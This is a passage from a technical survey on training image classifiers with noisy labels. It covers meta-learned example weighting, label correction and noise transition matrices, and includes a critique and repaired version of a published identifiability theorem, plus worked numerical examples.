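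The three updates are the same as for a noise matrix, except that the second one changes the weighting network. The hypergradient contains the same inner products as before, but they now adjust a single curve, shared by all examples, that maps loss to weight. Each noisy example raises the curve at its own loss if its gradient has a positive inner product with the clean gradient, and lowers it if the inner product is negative.

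Suppose examples A, B and C have losses of 0.2, 2.5 and 2.4. A pushes the weight curve up at 0.2. At the high-loss end, B pushes it down with strength 0.6 and C pushes it up with strength 0.2. A smooth curve can't both rise and fall at nearly the same loss, so it falls there, and C loses weight even though its gradient agreed with the clean one. The advantage is that the weights depend on many examples at once and change slowly. Shu and colleagues tracked ten wrongly labelled images and found that their weights settled during training, while those from Learning to Reweight kept fluctuating.

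Earlier methods required the user to choose the shape of the curve relating an example's loss to its weight. Users usually chose a falling curve for noisy labels, since a high loss suggests a wrong label, and a rising curve for rare classes, since a high loss suggests an example from a rare class. Meta-Weight-Net learned a falling curve under symmetric noise and a rising one when some classes were rare. On a million web photographs of clothing, it learned a curve that rose at low losses and fell at high ones, which gives more weight to difficult images but not to probably mislabelled ones.

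### Why one curve struggles with class-dependent noise

The loss doesn't show which class an error came from. Suppose a training set has 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, and annotators label 60% of the cats as dogs. The 400 images labelled "cat" are all correct, but 600 of the 1,600 labelled "dog" are wrong. Once the classifier recognises most cats, it may give a mislabelled cat a 5% probability of "dog" and an unusual but correctly labelled cat a 5% probability of "cat". Both images have a loss of 3.0, so the curve has to give them the same weight, although the first label is wrong and the second image is among the most useful for training.

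Wrong labels can even have a lower loss than correct ones. Early in training, the classifier may learn only how often each label occurs, and give every cat a probability of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". The correct labels then have a loss of 0.92 and the wrong ones 0.51, so a weighting curve that falls as the loss rises gives more weight to the wrong labels. A rising curve gives more weight to the correct labels at first, but to the wrong ones as soon as the classifier starts to recognise cats.

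Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) found in *CMW-Net* that Meta-Weight-Net learned a rising curve under 40% class-dependent noise. At 60% on CIFAR-10, it reached 68.6% accuracy, no better than ordinary training at 69.7%. Learning to Reweight, which has no shared curve, reached 88.2%, so the problem seems to lie in the curve rather than in weighting itself.

Their own method, CMW-Net, groups the classes into small, medium and large by the number of images with each label, and its weighting network learns a separate curve for each group, with one output per group. In the example above, "cat" would be a small class and "dog" a large one, so a high loss could raise the weight of a "cat" label and lower that of a "dog" label. CMW-Net reached 91.3% in the same setting, and the curves it learned under class-dependent noise followed this pattern.

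Class size is a useful clue here only because the label errors made some classes larger and others smaller. If annotators had confused cats and dogs equally in both directions and labelled the other classes correctly, every class would have kept its size, and CMW-Net could not have distinguished the noisy classes from the clean ones. On CIFAR-100 with 60% class-dependent noise, its advantage over Meta-Weight-Net was only 1.3 points. Shu and colleagues built the "clean" set in these experiments from the lowest-loss training images of each class, without checking their labels. The results are therefore a fairly good comparison of the curves but weaker evidence about the value of checked labels.

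Weighting alone discards information from images whose labels look suspicious. A version of CMW-Net that also corrects labels trains each example on the mixture v·ỹ + (1 − v)·z, where ỹ is the noisy label, v is the learned weight, and z is an average of the classifier's own recent predictions. Images with suspicious labels still contribute to training through z. Under 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, this change raised accuracy from 64.8% to 92.1%.

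### Meta Label Correction

*Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2019) uses the loss on the clean labels to train the label correction. Papers usually abbreviate both this method and Meta Loss Correction, the noise-matrix method of Wang and colleagues, to MLC.

Meta Label Correction adds a second network, the label corrector, to the classifier. The corrector takes the noisy label and the classifier's last-layer features for the image, and outputs a soft label, which is a probability for every class. The classifier trains on this soft label instead of the noisy one. The corrector can learn that the label "dog" is reliable on one kind of image and doubtful on another, whereas Meta-Weight-Net takes only the loss as input and so gives two images with equal losses the same weight.

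To see how the clean set can train the corrector, suppose that example B is a cat labelled "dog", and that the classifier gives cat, dog and horse a probability of 1/3 each. Each possible label would produce a different gradient:

| Label for example B | Gradient | Inner product with the clean gradient (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 |
| Cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Horse | (−0.2, −1.4) | −0.2 |

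Learning to Reweight uses only the "dog" row, so at best it can ignore the image. The hypergradient for a corrected label uses all three rows, so it moves probability from "dog" to "cat". The corrector's parameters then change so that similar images with the same noisy label receive a similar correction.

The corrector must be accurate for this to work, and one look-ahead step only roughly estimates how its labels affect the classifier. Zheng and colleagues therefore look k steps ahead, with k = 5 in their main experiments. An exact calculation would require storing a copy of the classifier for each step, so they instead carry the previous hypergradient forward, scale it by how well the new clean gradient agrees with the old one, and add the term for the current step. This method crudely approximates a matrix of second derivatives with the identity matrix. The number of steps made no difference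 at low noise, but above 60% noise more steps gave higher accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues compared the three approaches on CIFAR-10, averaging over two types of noise and ten noise levels. Meta Label Correction reached 86.8%, Gold Loss Correction 86.6% and Meta-Weight-Net 65.1%. Very high noise levels probably explain much of Meta-Weight-Net's lower accuracy, because reweighting examples can't help much when nearly every label is wrong. The classifier in Meta Label Correction also trains on part of each clean batch, which Meta-Weight-Net doesn't do. Gold Loss Correction's similar result is less surprising, since a noise matrix is well suited to these artificial errors.

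The corrector is also harder to train than a matrix or a curve. For CIFAR-10 it has about 18,000 parameters, compared with the matrix's 90 free entries, and the same 1,000 clean images guide both. Nguyen and Ta found that with 40% symmetric noise, the labels from their trained corrector were barely 60% accurate, no better than the noisy labels. They suggest that the corrector has no way to learn which labels are already right. In their runs on CIFAR-100 with the same noise, Meta Label Correction reached 39.1% accuracy and Meta-Weight-Net reached 52.6%, whereas Meta Label Correction was ahead in the averages that Zheng and colleagues reported.

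### EBOMLC

Nguyen and Ta's own method, Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction (EBOMLC), tries to make the corrector both cheaper and more accurate. It starts from the reformulation that the previous section described briefly. Let F(w) be the clean loss, and G(w, φ) the classifier's loss on the noisy set with the labels from a corrector with parameters φ. The value function G*(φ) is the lowest loss that any classifier could reach on those labels. The two-level problem then becomes

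minimise F(w) over w and φ, subject to Q(w, φ) = G(w, φ) − G*(φ) ≤ 0

Since G* is unknown, the algorithm estimates it by training a copy of the classifier for a few steps on noisy batches. It needs no hypergradient because w and φ are now variables of a single optimization problem.

At each iteration, the algorithm follows the clean gradient as closely as it can while still reducing Q at a minimum rate, which a constant δ sets. The resulting direction is

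∇F + β∇Q, with β = max(δ − ∇F·∇Q / ‖∇Q‖², 0)

For example, let δ = 0.25 and ∇F = (1, 0), and ignore the corrector's parameters. If ∇Q is (−0.6, 0.8), the two gradients conflict, so β is 0.85 and the direction is (0.49, 0.68). If ∇Q is (0.8, 0.6), the gradients agree, β is zero, the direction is (1, 0), and the noisy set has no effect on the update.

This helps to explain why the naive version overfits the clean set. In Meta Label Correction, the clean images mostly guide the corrector. In the reformulated problem, they train the classifier directly and at full strength, and the noisy set has no effect on an update when its gradient agrees strongly enough with theirs. Nguyen and Ta instead attribute the overfitting to β shrinking when ∇Q is large. But β then tends towards δ, not zero, so the noisy term β∇Q keeps growing with ∇Q.

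The corrector learns from the noisy set alone, and the results suggest that its labels had little influence. On CIFAR-10, the naive version's accuracy was between 66.8% and 67.8% at every symmetric noise rate from 0% to 80%. A method that made good use of the noisy labels should have done far better at 0% noise, when all of them were correct.

EBOMLC makes three changes:

1. **One inner step.** It estimates G* with a single training step instead of five. This makes ∇Q smaller, so wrong labels pull on the classifier less, and it saves computation.
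2. **A mixed clean loss.** The prediction that enters the clean loss is ρ·f(x) + (1 − ρ)·g(x, y), where f is the classifier, g the corrector and y the true label. With ρ = 0.2, most of the prediction comes from the corrector. The clean loss now has a direct gradient for the corrector, and a weaker one for the classifier.
3. **A barrier that allows for conflict.** If the clean and noisy gradients disagree about the corrector, the algorithm relaxes the minimum rate at which Q must fall. The formula for β then uses only the classifier's part of the inner product ∇F·∇Q. EBOMLC also multiplies β by a constant ξ = 0.5, because with ξ = 1 the clean loss failed to converge and test accuracy fell late in training.

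EBOMLC's single inner step is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that looking more steps ahead helps at high noise. In their method, extra steps give a more accurate estimate of how a label affects the clean loss, whereas in EBOMLC they make the classifier fit the corrected labels more closely, including the wrong ones.

A weakness of the mixed loss is that it never shows the corrector a wrong label together with the right answer. On a clean example, the corrector receives the true label as input and has to output the same label, so it can succeed by copying. This teaches it to leave correct labels alone, which the older corrector did badly, but only Q can teach it to change labels. To first order, reducing Q moves each corrected label towards the classifier's current prediction, because a training step on the corrected label moves the prediction towards that label. The corrector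 therefore learns to fix errors largely from the classifier, much as CMW-Net does when it mixes in predictions.

Nguyen and Ta tested the methods with 1,000 clean images and a small network, averaging three runs. Times are relative to EBOMLC:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% flip | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% flip | Training time |
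|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBOMLC | 89.6 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 58.2 | 35.4 | 58.1 | 1.00 |
| Naive version | 67.6 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 15.6 | 2.32 |
| Meta Label Correction | 86.1 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 39.1 | 15.6 | 57.5 | 2.28 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 86.2 | 64.4 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 23.3 | 47.6 | 0.33 |

EBOMLC takes less than half as long as Meta Label Correction and beats it in every setting. The naive version also avoids the hypergradient but takes as long as Meta Label Correction, so the speed-up depends on cutting the inner loop from five steps to one. Nguyen and Ta measured a twofold speed-up from that change alone in their own method.

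Gold Loss Correction takes a third of EBOMLC's time and was more accurate in four of the fourteen settings, all with noise of 20% or less, so its simple matrix may be the better choice when noise is mild. EBOMLC's advantage is clearest on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, where the next best method reached 23.3%. EBOMLC's δ, ρ and ξ were tuned by hand, and the comparisons of ρ and ξ report test accuracy, so the results may be slightly optimistic. The choice of ρ matters, since accuracy collapsed at 80% noise with ρ = 0.8.

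Some methods with "meta" in their name use no clean set. *TMLC-Net* (Li, 2025) trains a recurrent network to correct labels using each example's noisy label and the history of its loss and the classifier's uncertainty. The outer loss compares the network's output with a slightly smoothed version of the noisy label, on a held-out part of the noisy set. The network can therefore minimise this loss by repeating the noisy label it receives as input. TMLC-Net may still work as a form of regularisation, but it has no trusted labels against which to check its corrections.

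### What weights, labels and matrices can express

All three outer choices amount to changing the label that the classifier trains on. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the classifier's output scores is f − q, where f is the vector of predicted probabilities and q the target label. With a weight v on the noisy label ỹ, the gradient becomes

v(f − ỹ) = f − [vỹ + (1 − v)f]

So giving an example a weight of v has the same effect on that update as training at full weight on the mixture in brackets. A weight between 0 and 1 can put the target anywhere between the noisy label and the classifier's current prediction, but not outside that range.

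Forward correction also has an equivalent target. For an example with noisy label k, it is

q_i = T_ik f_i / Σ_j T_jk f_j

This is Bayes' rule. It gives the probability that the true class is i, if f is the belief before seeing the label and T holds the error rates. Take the X-ray from the first section, which the classifier thinks has a 60% chance of showing an opacity, and suppose that its noisy label is "no opacity":

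| Method | Equivalent target (opacity, no opacity) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0, 1) |
| Weight of 0.5 | (0.30, 0.70) |
| Noise matrix from the X-ray counts | (0.35, 0.65) |
| Corrected label | Any two probabilities that sum to 1 |

If the X-ray does show an opacity, only a corrected label can push the classifier above 60% on this image. Under the matrix, the label counts as weak evidence against an opacity, which is reasonable if the error rate is the same for every opacity. If the program that extracted the labels almost always missed faint opacities, a "no opacity" label would be almost no evidence against a faint one, and a corrector that takes the image's features as input could learn this.

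That freedom also allows new errors, whereas a poor weight only wastes an example or lets an existing error through.

Only the noise matrix describes how the errors arise, and radiologists can check its entries by re-reading more images. A weight of 0.3 does not describe the errors in this way, since it depends on the state of the classifier and changes during training. A corrected label's probabilities may be inaccurate even though they appear to describe the image, because the clean loss favors labels that train the classifier well.

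## Proofs that the clean loss recovers the true noise matrix

A learned noise matrix describes the labelling errors accurately only if it is close to the true one. Shu and colleagues offer a proof that Meta Transition Adaptation finds the true matrix. Their theorem is false as stated, but it holds under extra conditions, and those conditions show which data the method suits.

### The theorem and its proof

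The theorem covers the two-level problem in which the outer level chooses the noise matrix. It assumes that both levels use cross-entropy and that the clean examples are drawn independently from the clean distribution. It also assumes unlimited noisy data, so inner training uses the exact probabilities of the noisy labels. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the matrix T̂ that minimises the clean loss "can recover the ground-truth noise transition matrix in a certain probability".

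Let S be any candidate matrix, f_S the classifier that inner training produces with it, and p(x) the clean posterior. Let R(f) be the expected clean loss of a classifier f, and R_M(f) its average loss on the M clean examples. The proof has four steps:

1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Forward correction compares Sᵀf(x) with the noisy labels, so inner training with S gives Sᵀf_S(x) = Tᵀp(x) for every image.
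2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of M independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to lie from its expected value. It implies that R_M(f) and R(f) differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/2M), with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Compare the classifier trained with T̂ to the one trained with T. Step 2 limits how far each one's loss on the clean set can be from its expected loss. So if the two classifiers have similar losses on the clean set, they also have similar expected losses.
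4. Suppose that T̂ differs from T. If f_T̂ were still equal to p, then T̂ᵀf_T̂ would differ from Tᵀp, which contradicts step 1. So f_T̂ is not the clean posterior, and its clean loss is not the lowest possible. Minimising the clean loss therefore pushes T̂ towards T.

With 1,000 clean examples and δ = 0.05, the term in step 2 is 0.043. The expected loss of the learned classifier is then at most 0.086 above that of the classifier trained with the true matrix.

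### Problems with the sampling argument

Hoeffding's inequality applies to f_T because that classifier does not depend on the clean examples. It does not apply to f_T̂, because the outer level chose T̂ for its low loss on those same examples. The measured loss of f_T̂ is therefore likely to be lower than its expected loss.

The usual remedy is a bound that holds for all candidates at once, and it weakens as the number of candidates grows. With 100 candidate matrices, the term rises from 0.043 to 0.064. With ten classes and only ten possible values for each of the 90 free entries, there are 10⁹⁰ candidates, and the term rises to 0.32.

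The paper's appendix contains a bound that holds for all classifiers at once, but Shu and colleagues apply it to the noisy set. It limits the gap between the forward-corrected loss on N noisy examples and its expected value, and they introduce it by assuming that the true matrix is already known. The bound therefore supports training with the true matrix but gives no reason to think that the method will find it. In the appendix, M also stands for the largest possible loss instead of the size of the clean set, and a reader who misses this change would conclude that more clean data weakens the guarantee.

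The error bound in *DAC-MR*, a later paper from the same group, includes the complexity of whatever the outer level can choose, a kind of term that the theorem lacks. However, the paper's worked example is a representation shared between tasks, not a noise matrix.

Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, and Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss. The figure of 0.043 is correct for losses between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy exceeds 1 whenever the classifier gives the true class a probability below 0.37. Even if the classifier gave every class a probability of at least 0.01, the loss could reach 4.6, and the term would grow proportionally, from 0.043 to 0.20.

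The theorem also does not specify the "certain probability" or how the error in T̂ shrinks as the clean set grows, so it does not establish statistical consistency. The bound that Kye and colleagues prove for a matrix averaged from a clean batch does have an explicit rate.

### A low clean loss does not imply the right matrix

The fourth step fails even with unlimited clean data, so better sampling bounds would not fix the theorem. Suppose there are two equally common classes, a fifth of the labels in each are wrong, and the classes are perfectly separable, so every image belongs to one class with certainty. Then an image of class 1 has the noisy label 1 with probability 0.8.

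If the candidate flip rate is 0.1, the classifier's output q for class 1 satisfies 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.8, which gives q = 0.875 and a clean loss of 0.134. If the candidate rate is 0.3, the corrected probability cannot exceed 0.7, so the closest fit to 0.8 is q = 1. This prediction is correct, so the clean loss is zero.

The table compares this case with one where the images are ambiguous. Half belong to class 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1.

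| Candidate flip rate | Separable: clean loss | Separable: noisy loss | Ambiguous: clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0.406 |
| 0.1 | 0.134 | 0.500 | 0.362 |
| 0.2 (true) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.526 | infinite |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.592 | infinite |

In the separable case, the clean loss rules out every rate that is too low but none that is too high. The example meets all the conditions of the theorem, so the theorem is false as stated. The error is in the first step of the proof, which assumes that some classifier can always satisfy Sᵀf = Tᵀp, when none can at a candidate rate of 0.3.

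The wrong matrix does not harm classification here, since every rate from 0.2 up to (but not including) 0.5 gives a perfect classifier. But someone who uses the matrix to judge the labelling process might conclude that 40% of the labels are wrong when only 20% are.

In the ambiguous case, only the true rate minimizes the clean loss. If the candidate rate is too high, the classifier becomes too confident, and images from the less likely class have a very high loss. Above a rate of 0.26, the classifier's output reaches 1, which gives the less likely class a probability of zero and those images an infinite loss.

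Even here, the bound of 0.086 from the original proof would allow every flip rate from 0 to 0.25, which is much looser than the evidence warrants. With 1,000 clean images, the measured difference in clean loss between rates of 0 and 0.2 would be about 0.081, with a standard error of 0.011, so the true rate would almost certainly have the lower clean loss.

### A version of the theorem that holds

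The following argument is a new derivation, not a published result. Like the original theorem, it assumes class-dependent noise and unlimited noisy data, but it also assumes unlimited clean data and a classifier flexible enough to represent any set of probabilities. It adds three conditions:

- The true matrix T and every candidate S are invertible.
- The rows of every candidate sum to 1.
- Some images have a clean posterior with every probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the posteriors of these images span all K class directions. In other words, there are K kinds of such images with linearly independent posteriors.

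The first step is to split the expected clean loss of a classifier f into two parts:

R(f) = E[H(p(x))] + E[KL(p(x) ‖ f(x))]

H is the entropy of the clean posterior, which does not depend on f. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far f(x) is from p(x) and is zero only if they are equal. Training with S = T gives f = p, which attains the lowest possible clean loss. Any other candidate S that attains it must also give f_S = p.

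Now take an image from the third condition. Inner training with S chose f_S(x) to minimise

−Σ_j (Tᵀp)_j log (Sᵀf)_j

over all f whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. Since the solution is p, and p has no zero entries, the only active constraint is that the entries sum to 1. Setting the derivatives equal to a common constant λ gives

Σ_j S_ij r_j = λ for every class i, where r_j = (Tᵀp)_j / (Sᵀp)_j

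In matrix form, S r = λ1, where 1 is a vector of ones. Because the rows of S sum to 1, r = λ1 is a solution, and because S is invertible, it is the only one. So Tᵀp = λSᵀp. The entries of both Tᵀp and Sᵀp sum to 1, so λ = 1 and

Sᵀp = Tᵀp

Thus (S − T)ᵀp = 0 for K linearly independent vectors p, which is possible only if S = T.

The X-ray matrix from the first section shows why one kind of image is not enough. If every image had a 60% chance of showing an opacity, the noisy label would be "opacity" 42% of the time. The true matrix, with 0.658 and 0.063 in its "opacity" column, would fit, but so would a matrix with 0.7 and 0. Both would lead to an output of 0.60 and the same clean loss. Now add images with a 20% chance of an opacity, whose noisy label is "opacity" 18.2% of the time. If a and b are the two entries in the column, they must satisfy

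0.6a + 0.4b = 0.42 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.182

The only solution is a = 0.658 and b = 0.063.

The other conditions are also necessary. If the rows of S are all equal, S has no inverse, and the corrected output is the same whatever the classifier predicts, so every classifier, including the ideal one, solves the inner problem. If the rows need not sum to 1, T/2 gives the same classifier as T, because halving every corrected probability only adds a constant to the loss. Shu and colleagues state the two-level problem with entries between 0 and 1 but no condition on the rows, although the softmax parameters in their experiments make each row sum to 1.

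The condition on posteriors is what the separable example violates. For an image that certainly belongs to class i, the derivation gives only inequalities:

Σ_j S_lj T_ij / S_ij ≤ 1 for every other class l

With a true flip rate of 0.2, the left side is 1.89 for a candidate rate of 0.1 and 0.81 for a candidate rate of 0.3, so only 0.1 is excluded.

The noisy loss can supply the missing information. In the separable example, it rises when the candidate rate is too high, so 0.2 is the only rate that minimises both losses. The noisy loss also works in general if the outer level first finds all the matrices that minimise the clean loss, then picks the one of these with the lowest noisy loss. Since f_S = p for all of these matrices, the noisy loss is lowest only when Sᵀp = Tᵀp for every image. The posteriors of perfectly clear images then also count towards the K directions, and the strict inequality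 is no longer needed. The outer objective of Shu and colleagues, however, contains only the clean loss.

### From unlimited data to real training

The new argument shows which matrix is the answer only when the data are unlimited. With a finite clean set, nearly separable classes can behave like separable ones. Suppose that each image belongs to its likelier class with probability 0.999. With unlimited data, the clean loss would still identify the true flip rate of 0.2, since any rate above 0.2006 would make the expected loss infinite. But there is a 37% chance that all of 1,000 clean images belong to their likelier class. The measured clean loss is then 0.001 at the true rate and zero at any higher rate up to 0.5, so these wrong rates score slightly better than the true one. Photographs in standard benchmarks mostly have one clear class, so this example is probably closer to those experiments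 than the 90% case.

A finite noisy set causes a different problem if the network is large enough to fit each training image separately. Such a network minimises the corrected loss by giving every recorded label a probability of 1. With a flip rate of 0.2, the corrected probability is then 0.8, its maximum. The same happens for every candidate rate below 0.5, so the fully trained network memorises the noisy labels whichever matrix it uses. The choice of matrix then affects only how training reaches that point and what the network predicts on new images.

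Shu and colleagues remark that the solution on a finite noisy set approaches the ideal one as the set's size N grows. This is reasonable if the network's capacity is limited relative to N, but doubtful for the ResNet-34 in their CIFAR experiments, which has about 21 million parameters and sees about 50,000 images. In practice, a limited number of training passes and other forms of regularisation prevent some memorisation, but the classifier is then no longer the exact inner solution that the theorem describes.

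A proof about the exact minimiser also does not apply to the matrix the program returns, because a single look-ahead step can move even a correct flip rate away from its true value, as in the one-weight example.

### What noisy labels alone can determine

Without a clean set, even the best guarantees need assumptions of their own, partly because the classes can swap places. Suppose we exchange the rows of the X-ray matrix and let the classifier output the probability that there is no opacity. For the image with a 60% chance of an opacity, the noisy-label probability is still 0.4 × 0.063 + 0.6 × 0.658 = 0.42. A classifier that reverses every diagnosis therefore fits the noisy labels perfectly.

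*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) identifies this swapping as the familiar ambiguity of mixture models and notes that the noise rates would be undetermined even without it. Methods without a clean set usually rule out swaps by assuming each label is more common in its own class than in any other.

Whether the method recovers the true noise matrix T then depends on its anchor points. If the method picks an example x⁽ⁱ⁾ for each class i, the estimated matrix is T̂ = LT, where row i of L is the clean posterior of x⁽ⁱ⁾. This follows from the relation between clean and noisy posteriors, and Xia and colleagues give a version of it. If every example is a true anchor point, L is the identity matrix and T̂ = T. Otherwise, the rows of T̂ are weighted averages of the rows of T.

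Xia and colleagues propose T-Revision for data without exact anchor points. It estimates an initial matrix from the most confident examples, then learns a correction to that matrix together with the classifier from noisy data. The loss weights each example by the predicted clean probability of its recorded label divided by the predicted noisy probability. With the true matrix, this weighted loss converges to the clean loss as the noisy set grows. They rely on a heuristic, supported by experiments, that the learned correction leads to the true matrix.

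T can be identified under a weaker assumption than the existence of anchor points. With three classes, the rows of T are the corners of a triangle, and every noisy posterior lies inside it because it is a weighted average of the rows. Many triangles contain all the noisy posteriors, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, look for the smallest. They train the matrix and the classifier together on the noisy labels, with a penalty on the volume that the matrix encloses, and prove that this identifies T if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered".

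For example, suppose the clean posteriors are (0.7, 0.3, 0) and its five rearrangements. None is an anchor point, but the smallest triangle containing them still has the three pure classes as its corners. If the posteriors are instead (0.6, 0.4, 0) and its rearrangements, an inverted triangle with only 64% of the area also contains them. When symmetric noise changes at least a quarter of the labels, this smaller triangle corresponds to a valid noise matrix, and the method selects a wrong matrix.

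With two classes, the triangle becomes a line segment, and the smallest segment containing the examples ends at the two most extreme ones. The condition then amounts to having anchor points, so it adds nothing new for the X-ray problem.

Ambiguous images hurt the smallest-triangle approach but help the clean loss. Suppose the posteriors are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and its rearrangements. The smallest triangle is then wrong, because a triangle slightly smaller than the true one also fits. The clean loss has its unique minimum at T, because these posteriors have no zeros and span all three dimensions.

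The search for the smallest triangle also depends heavily on accurate estimates of the noisy posteriors. Cheng, Ning and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that deep networks often estimate these badly because they overfit. An overfitted network assigns too much probability to the recorded labels, which moves the points outward. The smallest triangle is then too large, and the estimated noise is too low.

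*A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning* (Lin, Pi and colleagues, 2023) places the anchor-point and smallest-volume methods in one framework and shows that they can remain inconsistent, even with infinite data, if the estimated noisy posterior is inaccurate. The paper's alternative, ROBOT, is also a two-level method, but it has no clean set, so it evaluates the matrix with a loss designed to be robust to label noise.

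de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, object that ROBOT's theory needs the minimiser of cross-entropy to be the only minimiser of the robust loss, which often fails. The mean absolute error, a standard robust loss, shows the problem. For an image that belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9, cross-entropy is lowest at an output of 0.9 but the mean absolute error at an output of 1.

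Their own method replaces the single anchor point with a group of examples. For each class, it learns a rule that accepts at least a set share of the data and makes the class's noisy label as common as possible among the accepted examples. The frequencies of the noisy labels in this group are the estimated row of T for that class, so the method does not have to estimate exact probabilities for any single image.

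The theorem of de Juan and colleagues splits the error in each entry into a sampling term, which shrinks as the group grows, and a bias. If the rule is the best possible, the bias is at most C times the share of accepted examples that truly belong to another class. C is 2 divided by the gap between the rate at which the class's own images receive its label and the highest rate at which any other class's images do.

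For the X-ray label "opacity", the gap is 0.658 − 0.063 = 0.595, so C is 3.4. If 10% of the purest group have no opacity, the guarantee bounds the error at 0.34, while the actual error is 0.06, the same as for the imperfect anchor point in the first section. More data does not eliminate either error.

The proof also accounts for the reuse of data, which Shu and colleagues overlook. The method learns its candidate rules on one half of the noisy data, then uses the other half both to choose a rule and to estimate the matrix, and the bound accounts for that choice. With ten classes, 250 accepted examples and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.21 for a rule fixed in advance and 0.28 for the best of 100 rules. For a version that can choose any threshold on a score, the term is 8.7, which makes the bound uninformative because no entry can be wrong by more than 1. In experiments on MNIST and on a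 set of images of letters, both versions still kept improving with more data, while the anchor-point estimate levelled off.

### What the clean set adds

Clean labels prevent the classes from being swapped, because a classifier that reverses the diagnoses has a high clean loss. They also remove the need for pure examples or widely scattered posteriors. With unlimited clean data, the clean posterior p(x) is known, and the noisy data give Tᵀp(x), so T solves a set of linear equations. The solution is unique if the posteriors span all K dimensions, whether the classes are perfectly separable or every image is ambiguous.

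If the posteriors do not span all directions, no method that sees the clean and noisy labels on separate images can generally identify T. Suppose cars, vans and trucks each make up a third of the images, but no image feature helps to tell cars from vans. The posterior then always gives cars and vans equal probability, so the equations determine only the average of their two rows of T. One could raise the error rate for cars and lower it for vans by the same amount without changing the distribution of either data set.

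The noisy labels of the clean images would solve this problem. If a dataset records both labels for each checked image, one can count how often each true class received each label, without any condition on the posteriors or any trained network. These pairs often exist, because people usually choose the images to check from the noisy set, but Meta Transition Adaptation does not use them. Counting gives the average error rates for each class even if the errors also depend on the image. According to *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023), identifying the matrices without true labels is substantially harder in that case.

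## Error rates for estimating label noise from a small clean sample

Counting pairs of labels estimates T_ij as the share of checked images of true class i that carry the label j. With m checked images of class i, the standard error of this estimate is √(T_ij(1 − T_ij)/m). For a true rate of 0.2, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 checked images and 0.13 with 10.

If radiologists re-read a random tenth of the X-ray benchmark, they would see about 600 images with an opacity and 2,070 without. The standard error would be 0.019 for the share of opacities that the labels miss (0.342) and 0.005 for the share of images without an opacity that the labels wrongly mark as having one (0.063). That is accurate enough for most two-class problems.

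A noise matrix for 100 classes has 9,900 free entries, while experiments typically use 1,000 clean labels, or ten per class. Under 40% symmetric noise, each off-diagonal entry is about 0.004, but an estimate from ten images can only be a multiple of 0.1, so about 96% of these entries are estimated as zero. Forward correction then treats most of the real errors as impossible, so a mislabelled image has a very high loss until the classifier changes its prediction to fit the wrong label. Estimation is much easier if the noise is known to be symmetric, because only one rate is unknown, and 1,000 clean labels give an estimate of it with a standard error of 0.015.

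The checked images must also be a random sample of their true class. Suppose radiologists re-read 1,000 images labelled "opacity" and 1,000 labelled "no opacity", and find an opacity in about 753 of the first group and 96 of the second. Counting them directly would give an estimate that 89% of opacities are labelled correctly, when the true figure is 66%. Weighting the two groups by how often each label occurs in the whole collection removes the error.

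### The bias of Gold Loss Correction

Gold Loss Correction needs fewer clean images because it averages predicted probabilities instead of counting labels. If the classes are perfectly separable and the noise is class-dependent, every image is an anchor point. One clean image per class would then give the exact matrix, provided that the first network models the noisy labels perfectly. Accuracy therefore depends more on how well that network learns from the noisy set, which is large.

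This may be why FasTEN works with one clean image per class in each batch, but the theory does not prove it. The error bound of Kye and colleagues contains the term 2exp(−2ε²K), where K is the number of clean images per class and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. At K = 1, this term is at least 0.27 for any ε. Kye and colleagues acknowledge that they could not make the bound tight. Their proof also assumes that the noisy labels stay fixed, but FasTEN corrects them during training.

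When classes overlap, the averaged estimate is biased. Take the ambiguous example from the previous section, in which half the images belong to class 1 with probability 0.9, the other half with probability 0.1, and the flip rate is 0.2. The noisy label is 1 with probability 0.74 in the first half and 0.26 in the second. Of the clean images of class 1, 90% come from the first half, so the average is

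0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.692

In general, the estimate converges to LT, where T is the true noise matrix and L_il is the average probability of class l among images of true class i. In this example, the diagonal entries are 0.82 in L and 0.8 in T, so the method estimates a flip rate of 0.308 instead of 0.2. More clean or noisy data will not correct this error. Imperfect anchor points cause the same kind of error.

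By contrast, the clean loss identifies the true rate in this ambiguous example but not when the classes are separable. Meta Transition Adaptation can benefit from both the clean loss and the Gold Loss Correction estimate, because it starts from that estimate, which is accurate when the classes are separable and the clean loss can't correct it.

When classes overlap, the two steps of Gold Loss Correction, averaging and forward correction, also rely on conflicting assumptions. Averaging is valid if the noisy label depends only on the image, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume, while forward correction is valid if it depends only on the true class. If both held for an image that might be a cat or a dog, the cat and dog rows of T would have to be equal, and noisy labels could not be used to distinguish cats from dogs. So when annotators see only the image, the averaged matrix is right but forward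 correction with it is approximate, whereas when a program adds noise to the true labels, forward correction is right but the averaged matrix is biased.

### Shifting the decision threshold

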